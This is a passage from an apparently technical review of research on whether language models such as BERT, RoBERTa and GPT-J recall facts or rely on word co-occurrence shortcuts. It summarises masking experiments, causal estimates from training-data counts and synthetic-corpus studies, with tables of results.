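Hiding the close words lowered accuracy most, followed by the co-occurring words and then the knowledge-dependent words. All 17 models showed this order, apart from one tie. BERT-base's accuracy fell from 36.23% to 2.67% without the close words, to 19.68% without the co-occurring words and to 22.05% without the knowledge-dependent words. Hiding random words lowered it to 26.71%. Li and colleagues concluded that masked models capture facts ineffectively because they rely on the wrong associations.

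### Differences between the models

The two versions of BERT-large differ in masking strategy. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a word together, and SpanBERT's training hides runs of adjacent words. Both versions are much more accurate than the original BERT-large, so their accuracy can fall further when context words are hidden, which makes their raw dependence scores hard to compare with the original's. Dividing each loss of accuracy by the model's starting accuracy helps with this comparison.

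| Share of original accuracy lost | Close | Co-occurring | Knowledge-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 93% | 48% | 40% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 77% | 48% | 30% |
| SpanBERT-large | 68% | 49% | 29% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 50% | 34% |

By this measure, the models trained by masking whole words or spans depend less on the words next to the blank. But they do not depend more on the subject and relation, and the share they lose when co-occurring words are hidden is almost unchanged. The same group later designed a masking strategy around facts that the rest of the sentence determines.

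Some ALBERT models evidently lose much of their accuracy when any extra words are masked, so their raw scores are weak evidence of which words they use. Hiding random words hurts ALBERT-xxlarge about two and a half times as much as it hurts BERT-base. The smallest ALBERT of the same version fell from 32.76% to 3.63% accuracy whether the team hid random words or knowledge-dependent ones. An earlier version of the same size lost only 11 points when the team hid random words.

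### How much the ranking shows

The large effect of close words is the least certain part of the result. Neighbouring words carry grammar as well as meaning. Without "died" and "was", the Columbus sentence has five blanks in a row, and nothing indicates that a date begins at the second. The control hides random words, which are usually scattered, so it doesn't reproduce this damage. Long runs of masks are also rare in BERT's training. At BERT's 15% rate, training selects five particular neighbours together about once in 13,000 times. SpanBERT's smaller loss may be partly due to training on such runs. A fairer experiment would swap the neighbours for other words that keep the sentence grammatical.

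The comparison between co-occurring and knowledge-dependent words is better controlled, but its result varies by model. After subtracting the effect of hiding random words, BERT-base has a dependence of 0.070 on co-occurring words and 0.050 on knowledge-dependent ones, a small difference. The difference is between 0.07 and 0.10 for whole-word BERT, SpanBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT-xxlarge. Among the models that extra masks do not disrupt, SpanBERT shows the difference most clearly. Hiding the subject and relation lowers its performance by only 0.02 more than hiding random words does, while hiding co-occurring words lowers it by 0.12 more.

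About 44% of the knowledge-dependent words, including "Columbus", are also co-occurring words for the same sentence. Li and colleagues argue that this overlap is harmless because each score is an average over a set of sentences and the sets rarely coincide. But the shared words bring the two averages closer, so the real difference may be larger than measured.

True facts also produce co-occurrence, which is one reason for the overlap and makes the result harder to interpret. People who write about Columbus often mention the date of his death, so dependence on a co-occurring word can be a sign of stored knowledge as well as of a shortcut. PMI also gives low values to very common words, so a high-PMI group would probably leave out the "of" in "member of parliament" and might leave out "member" too. Most of the phrase would instead fall into the close group, where the effect of hiding it would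 be mixed with the effect of losing grammatical information.

In Ana's case the categories could even be misleading. For the answer "Congress", the co-occurring words would probably include "elected" and "US" from the first sentence, which state the relevant fact. A model that depended on them would be doing what a reader wants. Hiding "member of" and the first sentence separately would be more informative, but Li and colleagues tested single sentences taken from the likely training text, not new texts that state new facts.

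These experiments measure how input words causally affect a prediction. A separate but related question is how word counts in the training text affect it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether OLMo, a next-word model, recalls it.

### Asking for the same fact in other words

The second half of the study tests whether some kinds of dependence are associated with better recall of stored facts. The team queried the models about the same facts with short cloze prompts, using 328 templates for 38 relations. For each fact, they multiplied the average reciprocal rank by the share of pairs of wordings that produced the same top answer, so a model had to be both accurate and consistent to score well. They included only facts whose object the model had already ranked first in the Wikipedia sentence.

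The table shows the correlation between this score and each kind of dependence.

| Model | Close | Co-occurring | Knowledge-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.22 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| SpanBERT-large | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (version 2) | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

These correlations are weak, since even one of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between facts. The positive correlation is also unsurprising. The short prompts contain little except the subject and relation, so if a model's prediction in the original sentence depends on exactly those words, the model will tend to do well on the short prompt.

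The model ranked every one of these objects first, so its dependence on close words is 1 minus the object's reciprocal rank after the team hid those words. A high value means that the model could not recover the object without its neighbours, even though the subject and relation usually remained visible. The negative correlation means that the model was also somewhat worse at recalling such facts in a new wording. So for some correct answers, the model seems to have learned a particular wording better than the fact itself.

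In one extreme case, SpanBERT-large was given a sentence about Kimwenza, a community in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, that ends "in the south of the capital, Kinshasa". Hiding the knowledge-dependent words lowered the score for "Kinshasa" by 0.86, roughly a fall from first place to seventh. Hiding the close or co-occurring words had no effect. SpanBERT then ranked "Kinshasa" first in all three short prompts about Congo's capital.

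The other sentence is about Drayton, a hamlet near the English town of Daventry. The close words had an effect of 0.95, the co-occurring words had an effect of 0.85, and the knowledge-dependent words had no effect. SpanBERT failed on every short prompt. The paper is unclear about which word was hidden, because its discussion gives "England" but the answer to the prompts is "Daventry". If the word was "Daventry", the sentence mentions the town twice, and the model may have copied one mention from the other, as it might copy a misprime.

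Li and colleagues also found that dependence on close words rises with accuracy on the original sentences. They interpret this and the poorer results on short prompts as overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Part of the rise comes from how dependence is measured, because if a model already ranks the right word low, its score cannot fall far when those close words are hidden.

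### Revealing one word at a time

If either of two words is enough to identify the answer, hiding only one of them changes nothing, so the experiment can miss both clues. In *Reconstruction Probing*, Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2022) instead hid every word except one and measured how much that word helped the model recover the others. They tested three masked models: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The targets were ordinary words in 10,000 sentences outside the models' training text, so the results don't directly concern stored facts or facts in context.

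For the sentence "Buddy chased the cat", the procedure is:

1. Run the whole sentence through the model and save the list of numbers that represents "Buddy" at each layer. These lists can carry information about the other words.
2. Run the sentence again with every word except "Buddy" masked, inserting the saved numbers for "Buddy" at each layer.
3. Record the probability p that the model gives to "chased" in its original position.
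4. Run a sequence of masks alone, with no information about word order, and record the probability q of "chased". This is the model's lexical prior, its general tendency to produce that word.

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

log odds ratio = ln { [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] }

For example, if the saved word raised the probability of "chased" from 0.001 to 0.01, the score would be about 2.3. Comparing against the prior keeps a common word from scoring well just because the model often predicts it.

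A single word helped most in predicting words that were near it or directly linked to it by grammar. The information was usually too vague to identify the missing word. The original word was among BERT's top ten guesses only 22.1% of the time, and about 8% of the time for the other two models.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the saved numbers with those the model assigns to "Buddy" and its position before it processes any other word. Most of the gain remained. For RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the information added by the full sentence generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. It often hurt when the two words formed a frequent pair, such as "United" and "States" or "according" and "to". As with "Hong Kong", one word is enough to predict the other, and the rest of the sentence only makes that prediction weaker.

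This is close to direct evidence that masked models have the associations a co-occurrence shortcut would rely on, since a model can complete a familiar pair from one word and its position, without any sentence around it. However, the test includes no competing evidence, so it can't show that the model would still complete the pair when other context favoured a different word. Kim and colleagues also reject the idea that context is harmful in general. They suspect that the result comes partly from the unusual inputs, since the models never learned to work with a transplanted word surrounded by masks.

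### Learned dependencies and grammar

Other researchers have used the same kind of measurement to argue that masked models learn more than which words occur together. In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) start from a weakness of plain PMI, which is that two words can occur together only because they belong to the same topic. "Minister" and "ballot" both appear in political news, but a reader who already knows that the text is about politics learns less about one from seeing the other.

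Their remedy is conditional mutual information, which measures how much one word reveals about another when all the other words are already known:

I(x; y | rest) = average of log [ p(x | y, rest) / p(x | rest) ]

The average runs over possible words for both positions. Zhang and Hashimoto prove that the topic can add little to this measure if the rest of the sentence reveals it. The topic adds at most twice the uncertainty that remains about it given the rest of the sentence. They also prove that a masked model with a low enough loss estimates the measure accurately. Masked training therefore tends to make a network learn direct dependencies between words and discount those that come only from a shared topic.

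To check whether these dependencies resemble grammar, they used BERT-base to compute the measure for every pair of words in a sentence. They then connected the words into a tree, favouring the pairs with the strongest dependence. The table gives the percentage of links that match human grammatical annotations. The test used 389 sentences of at most ten words and 200 longer ones averaging 24 words.

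| How the words are linked | Short sentences | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.5 | 9.1 |
| By plain PMI | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| By PMI given the rest, from BERT | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Each word to its neighbour | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| By conditional mutual information, from BERT | 58.7 | 50.6 |

BERT's dependencies match grammar far better than plain PMI does, but only three to five points better than linking each word to its neighbour. The differences are larger for some types of link. On a bigger sample, BERT's trees found 59% of the links between a verb and its direct object, compared with 30% for linking neighbours, but only 51% of the links inside numbers, compared with 93%.

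Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, found weaker evidence for grammar with a similar method. They hid one word, measured how much its log-probability fell when they also hid a second word, and built trees from the results. BERT-base's trees matched 46% of the annotated links, while simply linking neighbouring words matched 49%. They used only the words in the sentence and did not average over alternatives. Zhang and Hashimoto's version without averaging also falls below the neighbour baseline. The evidence for grammar beyond adjacency therefore depends on the averaging step and on particular relations such as direct objects.

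Hoover and colleagues' results also support Li and colleagues' view that nearby words are important. In BERT-base's trees, 72% of the links join neighbouring words, compared with 49% in the human annotations. This tendency was weaker in XLNet, which learns to predict words in random orders. Hoover and colleagues suggest that this training makes XLNet use a wider set of words.

Masked models may also do well without learning much grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained masked models on sentences with shuffled word order, then fine-tuned them for other tasks. The models still reached high accuracy on many of these tasks. Sinha and colleagues attribute the success of masked training mostly to higher-order co-occurrence, meaning which words appear together in larger groups and not only in pairs. However, success on these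 later tasks doesn't show that a model trained on normal text ignores grammar.

The disagreement matters less for stated facts than it might seem. The words in "member of parliament" have direct grammatical links to one another, so a model that learned grammar perfectly would still have learned the phrase. Grammar also doesn't determine whether the missing word is "parliament" or "congress". Zhang and Hashimoto's argument does give a reason to expect a masked model to learn more than a table of word pairs, because its training rewards it for estimating what each word adds once the others are known.

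### Protection against misleading words in later tasks

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) argues that masked training can make a network rely less on shortcuts. The paper addresses simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to use a few easily learned cues and neglect the rest. For example, a network that learns to detect hate speech may treat the word "gay" as a sign of hatred because it often appears in hateful posts. Chiang calls such a cue a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label well but not perfectly in the training data, while the surrounding context determines the label.

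Let X₁ be the misleading word, X₂ its context and Y the label. A masked model learns Π = P(X₁ | X₂), its expectation of which word will appear in that context. Chiang proves that, if the expectation is exact,

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. The reasoning is short. Once Π is known, the word itself gives no further information about the context. Since the context fixes the label, the word gives no further information about the label either. The expectation is therefore at least as useful as the word, and Chiang also shows that a simple method can learn from it just as fast. A network that has this alternative available may be less likely to fix on the word.

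In a toy experiment, a cue that gave 96% accuracy on its own slowed the training of a small two-layer network. With 500 possible contexts, the network needed 1,953 training steps to reach perfect accuracy, but only 857 if it had first learned to predict the cue from the context. Learning to predict the cue first made no real difference when the cue didn't help predict the answer.

Chiang then tested masked models on two real tasks, finding names in text and detecting hate speech. The main comparison is between models whose pretraining never hid the misleading words and models whose pretraining instead left an equal number of random words unhidden. In name finding, the misleading cue is the name itself, which a model can memorise, so the test used unfamiliar names. For hate speech, the table shows how often a model wrongly flagged harmless posts that mention a minority group.

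| Pretraining | Score on unfamiliar names (F1, higher is better) | Harmless posts flagged (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 46.3% |
| Misleading words never hidden | 53.2 | 32.5% |
| Random words left unhidden instead | 56.5 | 25.7% |
| Ordinary random masking | 56.5 | 25.1% |

Hiding the misleading words during pretraining helped, as the theory predicts, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement on names and a third of the improvement on hate speech. The rest came from masked pretraining that never required the network to predict those words.

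In *The Distributional Hypothesis Does Not Fully Explain the Benefits*, Chiang and Yogatama (2023) looked for another source of robustness by training small models on an artificial language with two synonyms for every meaning. Masked pretraining helped the models cope when the correlations between meanings changed after fine-tuning, whether or not the synonyms had appeared in similar contexts. Learning which words are interchangeable therefore doesn't explain this benefit.

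These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because they concern different predictions. Chiang studied classifiers that read a misleading word in the input, while Li and colleagues studied models that fill a blank. The theorem also assumes that the model's expectations are exact, and a shortcut would make them inexact. If "member of" leads a model to expect "parliament" despite Ana's election to Congress, a classifier built on that expectation inherits the mistake. Chiang acknowledges a related limit: a network may base its expectation for one word on another, misleading word.

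## Evidence from training data: observed counts and controlled corpora

Adding words to a prompt, or hiding them as Li and colleagues did, shows what a prediction depends on, but not what in the training text produced that dependence. To study this, researchers either count words in the text a model was trained on and compare the counts with its answers, or write the training text themselves to control how often each fact appears. Most of this work tests stored facts, and only part of it uses masked models.

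### Estimating a cause from counts

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in [MASK]" with "Chicago", the city that occurs most often with his name. Their co-occurrence count may explain the answer, but something else could have caused both. The direct test would be to change the counts, retrain the model and ask again, which takes too much computation for many large models. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions*, by Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, instead estimates the result of such an experiment.

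The team tested three explanations for a model's answers. Two are the shortcuts described earlier: pattern-object co-occurrence, in which the model follows the wording, and subject-object co-occurrence, in which it follows the subject. The third is exact match, in which the model has memorised a whole sentence and repeats its object.

They began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In theirs, facts about the world affect which names occur together, and both affect the sentences people write. The sentences make up the dataset, the dataset shapes the model, and the model and prompt together produce the answer. The graph identifies the confounders, which are quantities that influence both the suspected cause X and the outcome Y. If Z stands for the confounders, the adjustment is:

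P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Here do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results.

An invented example shows the effect of adjusting for co-occurrence counts. Suppose a model predicts a subject's most frequent companion 60% of the time when the pair has a high count and 20% of the time when the count is low. For the second most frequent companion, the rates are 30% and 10%. If 80% of the most frequent companions but only 20% of the second most frequent have high counts, the raw rates are 52% and 14%, a difference of 38 points. Weighting the high-count and low-count groups equally reduces the difference to 20 points, the average of 30 and 10. The other 18 points arise because the most frequent companions have high counts more often.

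For subject-object co-occurrence, Elazar and colleagues adjusted for the size of the count, which they grouped into five ranges. For pattern-object co-occurrence, they adjusted for whether the complete sentence appears in the training text. For exact match, they adjusted for the wording, whether the claim was true, and the subject-object count.

They also matched each case with a close alternative. The browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so they compared how often a model answers "Apple" with how often it answers "Google". Both are companies, so a model gets no credit merely for choosing the right kind of word. The team also wrote 194 "anti-patterns" to detect models that ignore the relation. These keep the kind of answer but change the meaning. For example, "Safari is a product of [MASK]" becomes "Safari was sold to [MASK]".

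### How large the effects are

All 32 models in the study are masked language models. They are the two original BERTs, four ALBERTs, 25 reruns of BERT-base that differ in their random starting weights and the order of the training text, and a RoBERTa-base that the team trained on BERT's data because RoBERTa's original data is not public. The counts come from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the text these models learned from.

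The table gives estimated effects in percentage points. The two co-occurrence columns show how much more often a model gave the most frequent object than the matched alternative. The exact-match column shows how much more often a model gave the right object when the exact sentence appeared in training than when only another wording did.

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
|---|---|---|---|
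| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| BERT-base, average of 25 reruns | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.38 | 3.10 | 14.51 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

A system that always answered correctly would score below 2 in every column, so knowing the facts does not fully explain these effects. Untrained networks score close to zero, except on pattern-object co-occurrence, where they range from −3.5 to 3.6. ALBERT-base's score of 3.1 in that column is therefore within the range of noise.

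The reruns also weaken the evidence that larger models rely less on phrases. BERT-large has a smaller pattern-object effect than the original BERT-base, but the original seems to be an unusual run. The 25 reruns are the same size as BERT-base, and their effect averages 9.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The ALBERT models show no clear trend with size either.

In RoBERTa, the relative strength of the two co-occurrence effects is reversed compared with BERT and ALBERT. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be because those two models had a second training task, about pairs of sentences, that RoBERTa lacks. This explanation is hard to check with only one retrained RoBERTa.

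The team saved that model after each of its 83 passes through the data. Both co-occurrence effects settled after about 20 passes. The exact-match effect stayed around zero for 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.4. The model therefore learned the shortcuts well before it began to memorise whole sentences, and more training did not remove them.

### Where "member of" falls

Ana's prompt, "Ana is a member of [MASK]", is an example of pattern-object co-occurrence. Elazar and colleagues also estimated the effects for each relation separately, averaging over the 25 reruns of BERT-base, and "member of" had the largest pattern-object effect.

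| Relation | Type of effect | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Member of | Pattern-object | 50.34 |
| Genre | Pattern-object | 50.31 |
| Country of citizenship | Pattern-object | 0.02 |
| Capital of | Pattern-object | 0.41 |
| Capital of | Subject-object | 57.64 |
| Place of birth | Subject-object | 1.93 |
| Member of | Exact match | 20.46 |

The average pattern-object effect for these models is 9.1, so "member of" is an extreme case. For "capital of", by contrast, the answer depends heavily on which object usually appears with the subject and hardly at all on the wording. The subject-object effect for places of birth is small, so the Obama example is a poor guide to how these models usually answer questions about birthplaces.

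The "member of" prompts are about which organisation someone or something belongs to, and the models' answers were restricted to the relation's correct answers. The 50-point figure is therefore not a direct comparison of "parliament" and "congress". The prompts also contained no fact that could have corrected the answer, so they show how strong the phrase is when nothing in the context competes with it.

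### When the estimates are causal

These estimates are causal only if the graph is correct and includes every confounder. The second condition, called ignorability, can't be tested with more of the same data. A sensitivity analysis could calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result, but Elazar and colleagues left that to later work.

One possible confounder that the graph omits is a word's overall frequency. A very common word is likely to have the highest count for many phrases, and a model might predict it more often simply because it is common. In Ana's case, this tendency would produce "parliament", just as a memorised phrase would.

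If a fact never appeared in training, a model can reasonably guess from associations, for example that a person with an Italian name was born in Rome. Elazar and colleagues argue that this justification does not apply to their test, because its facts come from a database based on Wikipedia, which the models were trained on. However, a model can be trained on a fact without storing it, and in that case the shortcut still gives the best available answer.

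### When the prompt matters more than the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked for phrase-driven answers by changing the test facts rather than counting anything in the training text. In LAMA, a few answers are right for a large share of the prompts, so a model can score well by favouring them. Cao and colleagues built WIKI-UNI, a dataset in which every answer to a relation is equally common.

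The controlled dataset started with 50,000 Wikidata facts for each of LAMA's 41 relations. Within each relation, answers with fewer facts than the median were discarded, and the rest were trimmed to the median, so that every remaining answer had the same number of facts. This left about 70,000 facts, compared with 34,000 in LAMA. If BERT-large were retrieving stored facts, its answers on this dataset should have been just as evenly spread.

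| BERT-large | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts covered by the single commonest right answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Prompts covered by the five commonest right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Prompts covered by the model's five commonest predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Precision at one | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The distribution of the model's predictions was almost the same on both datasets, even though the right answers had changed completely. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between predictions on the two datasets was above 0.8. The team then removed the subject, leaving prompts such as "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". For more than half of the relations, predictions for the second blank still had a correlation above 0.6 with those for the full prompts.

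Cao and colleagues conclude that the prompt dominates and the subject has only a moderate influence. The precision figures suggest that this influence is not negligible. BERT-large beats a system that always gives the most common answer by 8 points on LAMA and by 15 on WIKI-UNI, which it could not do if its answers did not depend on the subject. It might be using stored facts or only clues in the subject's name. Part of the drop in precision may also occur because WIKI-UNI contains more facts with uncommon answers, which a model may have learned less well.

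The same study explains why some prompts seem to extract more knowledge than others. For the relation "work location", BERT-large scored 11.0% with "used to work in" and 40.3% with "was born in", although "was born in" describes a different relation. With the subject removed, the predictions from "was born in" happen to resemble LAMA's answers more closely. Across the benchmark, prompts found by automatic search raised precision from 30.4% to 40.4%, and they also matched the distribution of answers better. A higher score from a new prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model had already stored the facts.

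### What examples and added context contribute

Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each prompt, such as Obama's birthplace before a question about Steve Jobs's birthplace. None of the examples contained the right answer. BERT-large's precision rose from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly because the examples showed what kind of answer to give. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer ranked higher than before in 33% of cases, lower in 31%, and the same in the rest.

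On the "member of" relation, the examples made BERT-large predict an organisation, the correct type of answer, 16 points more often but lowered its precision by 15 points. RoBERTa-large gained 31 points on the same relation, so this result depends on the model.

In a third experiment, on facts in context, the team searched Wikipedia for a relevant paragraph and placed it before the prompt, as Petroni and colleagues had done. They then repeated the test with the answer masked wherever it appeared in the paragraph. The table gives precision at one.

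| Input | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 30.4 | 23.7 |
| With the paragraph | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| With the paragraph, answer masked | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| Prompts whose paragraph contains the answer, before and after adding it | 34.8 → 64.1 | 28.0 → 52.1 |
| Prompts whose paragraph lacks the answer, before and after adding it | 25.4 → 23.3 | 19.0 → 14.7 |

All of the net gain comes from the roughly 45% of paragraphs that contain the answer. Cao and colleagues call this answer leakage. The term fits a test of stored facts, but a model meant to use its context should use the answer it finds there.

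The masked paragraphs are more informative because the model can't copy the answer from them. About half of BERT-large's gain remained after masking, but only a tenth of RoBERTa-large's. BERT-large benefited most when it could work out the masked word from the rest of the paragraph. In those cases, its precision rose from 39.6% to 60.8%, compared with 28.8% to 35.8% in the others.

This is fairly close to the test needed for Ana's case, in which the text implies the answer without containing it. BERT-large did use such text, but its training data included Wikipedia, so it may have recalled some masked words from memory rather than inferring them from the paragraph.

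### Counts and size in next-word models

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, compared next-word models' answers with counts from the models' training data. They tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which have up to 6 billion parameters, on facts from LAMA. For each fact, they counted the documents in the Pile, the models' 800-gigabyte training collection, that contained both the subject and a possible answer.

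A system that picked the candidate sharing the most documents with the subject was right about 60% of the time when its choices were limited to answers that are correct for some subject of the relation. GPT-J did no better under the same restriction. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the word it chose shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. For example, it gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19.

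For the facts whose subject and answer occur together least, the figure rises from 38% to 95%. A high figure is expected here, because when the right answer shares almost no documents with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will share more. How often the wrong answers occur with the subject is a better indication. For these rarest facts, the right answer appears in about 1% of the documents that mention the subject, while GPT-J's wrong answer appears in 26% on average. That points to a real preference for words that often occur with the subject, although words like "London" appear in many documents whatever the subject. Kang and Choi report correlations without the adjustments that Elazar and colleagues made.

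Larger models recalled more facts, but their accuracy still fell as the counts fell. The same relationship held after fine-tuning on a set of facts. Kang and Choi then removed up to half of the fine-tuning facts, starting with those whose subject and answer occur together most. This helped the model learn the rare facts that remained but made no real difference on facts it had not seen in fine-tuning.

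Research on short phrases has found larger differences between small and large models. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared n-gram predictions with those of neural networks trained to predict the next word, at more than 1,400 points in training. The networks' predictions first came to resemble those based on single-word frequency, then those based on two-word sequences, and so on up to five. Later in training, the predictions of larger networks moved further away from those of the shorter n-gram models. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the networks gave to words.

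*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar sequence in models that learned to connect words in speech with descriptions of the surroundings. Co-occurrence accounted for their early progress but not their later gains.

A February 2026 study by Jacobs and Grobol, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compares language models with people on 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. Jacobs and Grobol ranked possible next words by their probabilities in Pythia, a family of next-word models trained on the Pile, and by counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

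The larger models also matched people's answers better, but even the largest gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people gave. Removing duplicate documents from the training text weakened the link with five-word counts, mainly in the smaller models. Jacobs and Grobol take this as a sign that small models are more prone to memorising repeated phrases.

Larger models have more room to store phrases and may also make better use of the rest of the sentence, so a weaker correlation does not mean that they no longer store the phrases. The finding is compatible with Kang and Choi's, because five-word counts reflect the wording next to a blank, while document counts reflect which names appear together. Larger models may rely less on the first kind of association and still rely on the second. The correlation was measured on completions that are ordinary words, not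 facts, and none of these studies tested whether the trend holds for masked models.

### Setting the frequency of each fact

Google showed 54,800 results for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta". We cannot tell from such counts whether a model that completes both sentences memorised both or inferred one from the other. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) avoided this problem in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* by training BERT from scratch on text they generated. Each sentence was a triple of made-up symbols for a subject, a relation and an object. They masked the object in the tests, so the results concern facts stored in a masked language model.

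In the frequency experiment, the corpus contained 800,000 unrelated facts in groups of 8,000. Facts in the first group appeared once each, those in the second twice, and so on up to 100 times. The model was a much smaller BERT with a single layer, so that it could not store every fact. It recalled almost none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times. Frequency must have caused this difference, because the facts were random and differed in nothing else.

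The threshold of 15 does not hold for BERT in general. In a second experiment with the same small model, most facts followed a pattern that many subjects shared, much as most birds can fly. The model recalled all of these facts, although each appeared only once. It also recalled about 80% of the exceptions, which were like a penguin that dives instead of flying. When Kassner and colleagues repeated each exception ten times, the model recalled all of them, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90% because it had limited space to store both.

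This is a controlled version of one part of Ana's problem. If "parliament" is the regular continuation of "member of" and "congress" is the exception, more examples of the exception should help the model learn it. But the synthetic exceptions were about particular subjects that appeared in the training data, whereas Ana did not.

### Rules that turn out to be associations

Kassner and colleagues also tested whether a larger BERT could infer facts that were missing from its training data. They built a separate corpus for each of six rules and left out some of the conclusions. For the symmetry rule, the training text might contain the fact that Barack married Michelle, and the model would be tested on whom Michelle married.

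| Rule | Example of the inference | Correct on unseen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so it is able to fly | 98.3% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so it has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so it is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Leopards outrun sheep and sheep outrun snails, so leopards outrun snails | 0.01% |

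The symmetry score is misleading. Half of the relations in that corpus were not symmetric, but BERT reversed nearly all of those facts too. The team then added relations with many clearly one-directional examples, and BERT still treated them as symmetric about 85% of the time. It had learned that two names belong together but not which came first, so a co-occurrence shortcut would give the same answers.

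BERT's performance on negation rose to 91% when Kassner and colleagues reduced the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, so that the model saw each pair of opposites more often. To check whether BERT had learned what "not" means, they added attributes without opposites. For 38% of these, the model tended to accept the same attribute with and without "not". The researchers conclude that BERT had learned which opposites go together rather than a general idea of negation.

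The ordinary versions of BERT and RoBERTa made a similar mistake. They often correctly completed "high is the opposite of [MASK]" with "low", but also tended to give "low" for "high is the same as [MASK]".

### Two ways of stating the same fact

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, by Zhang, Li and Wu, compares the two styles of text mentioned earlier. It tests LLaMA 3 and Gemma, which are next-word models rather than masked ones, on facts they stored during fine-tuning. These facts came in 20 pairs, like the one about Copperton.

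The narrative text states each fact directly, in ten wordings. The referencing text states it indirectly, through a temporary attribute. For example, using real names for clarity, one passage says that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, then adds that the capital of France is green. All three cities occur with "France" equally often in this passage, so a model cannot identify the capital from co-occurrence counts.

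After fine-tuning on the narrative text, the models gave the right capital a much higher probability than other cities. But they gave it almost the same probability after "The capital city of France is not" as after the same prompt without "not". Models fine-tuned on the referencing text distinguished the two prompts. The table gives accuracy on questions about the facts.

| Model and training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Question in reverse | Two facts combined |
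|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | 100 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | 100 | 98.8 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B, narrative | 100 | 53.1 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 7B, referencing | 95.0 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 81.2 |

Zhang, Li and Wu attribute the difference to the training loss. Once a model can predict every object in the narrative text from the words that occur with it, the loss is as low as it can go, and training no longer pushes the model to learn the fact in a more useful form. On referencing text, co-occurrence cannot lower the loss that far.

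They tested this idea by removing part of what the model had learned. In their analysis, the associations from narrative text lay mainly in the middle layers and the more flexible knowledge in the lowest third. After a first round of fine-tuning, they reset the upper two thirds of the layers to their values from before fine-tuning and trained on the same text again. In LLaMA 3 8B, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on combined facts. Training only the lower layers from the start did not help consistently, apparently because those layers then learned the co-occurrences.

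The gain was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where accuracy on questions that combine facts rose from 61.3% to 66.2%. Referencing text raised it to 74.6% without any resetting. Besides balancing the counts, each referencing passage gives the model practice at combining two statements, which may explain some of the improvement on combined questions. A further condition could separate the two effects by using passages that require the same reasoning but in which one city occurs more often with the country.

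### What counting misses and what synthetic text leaves out

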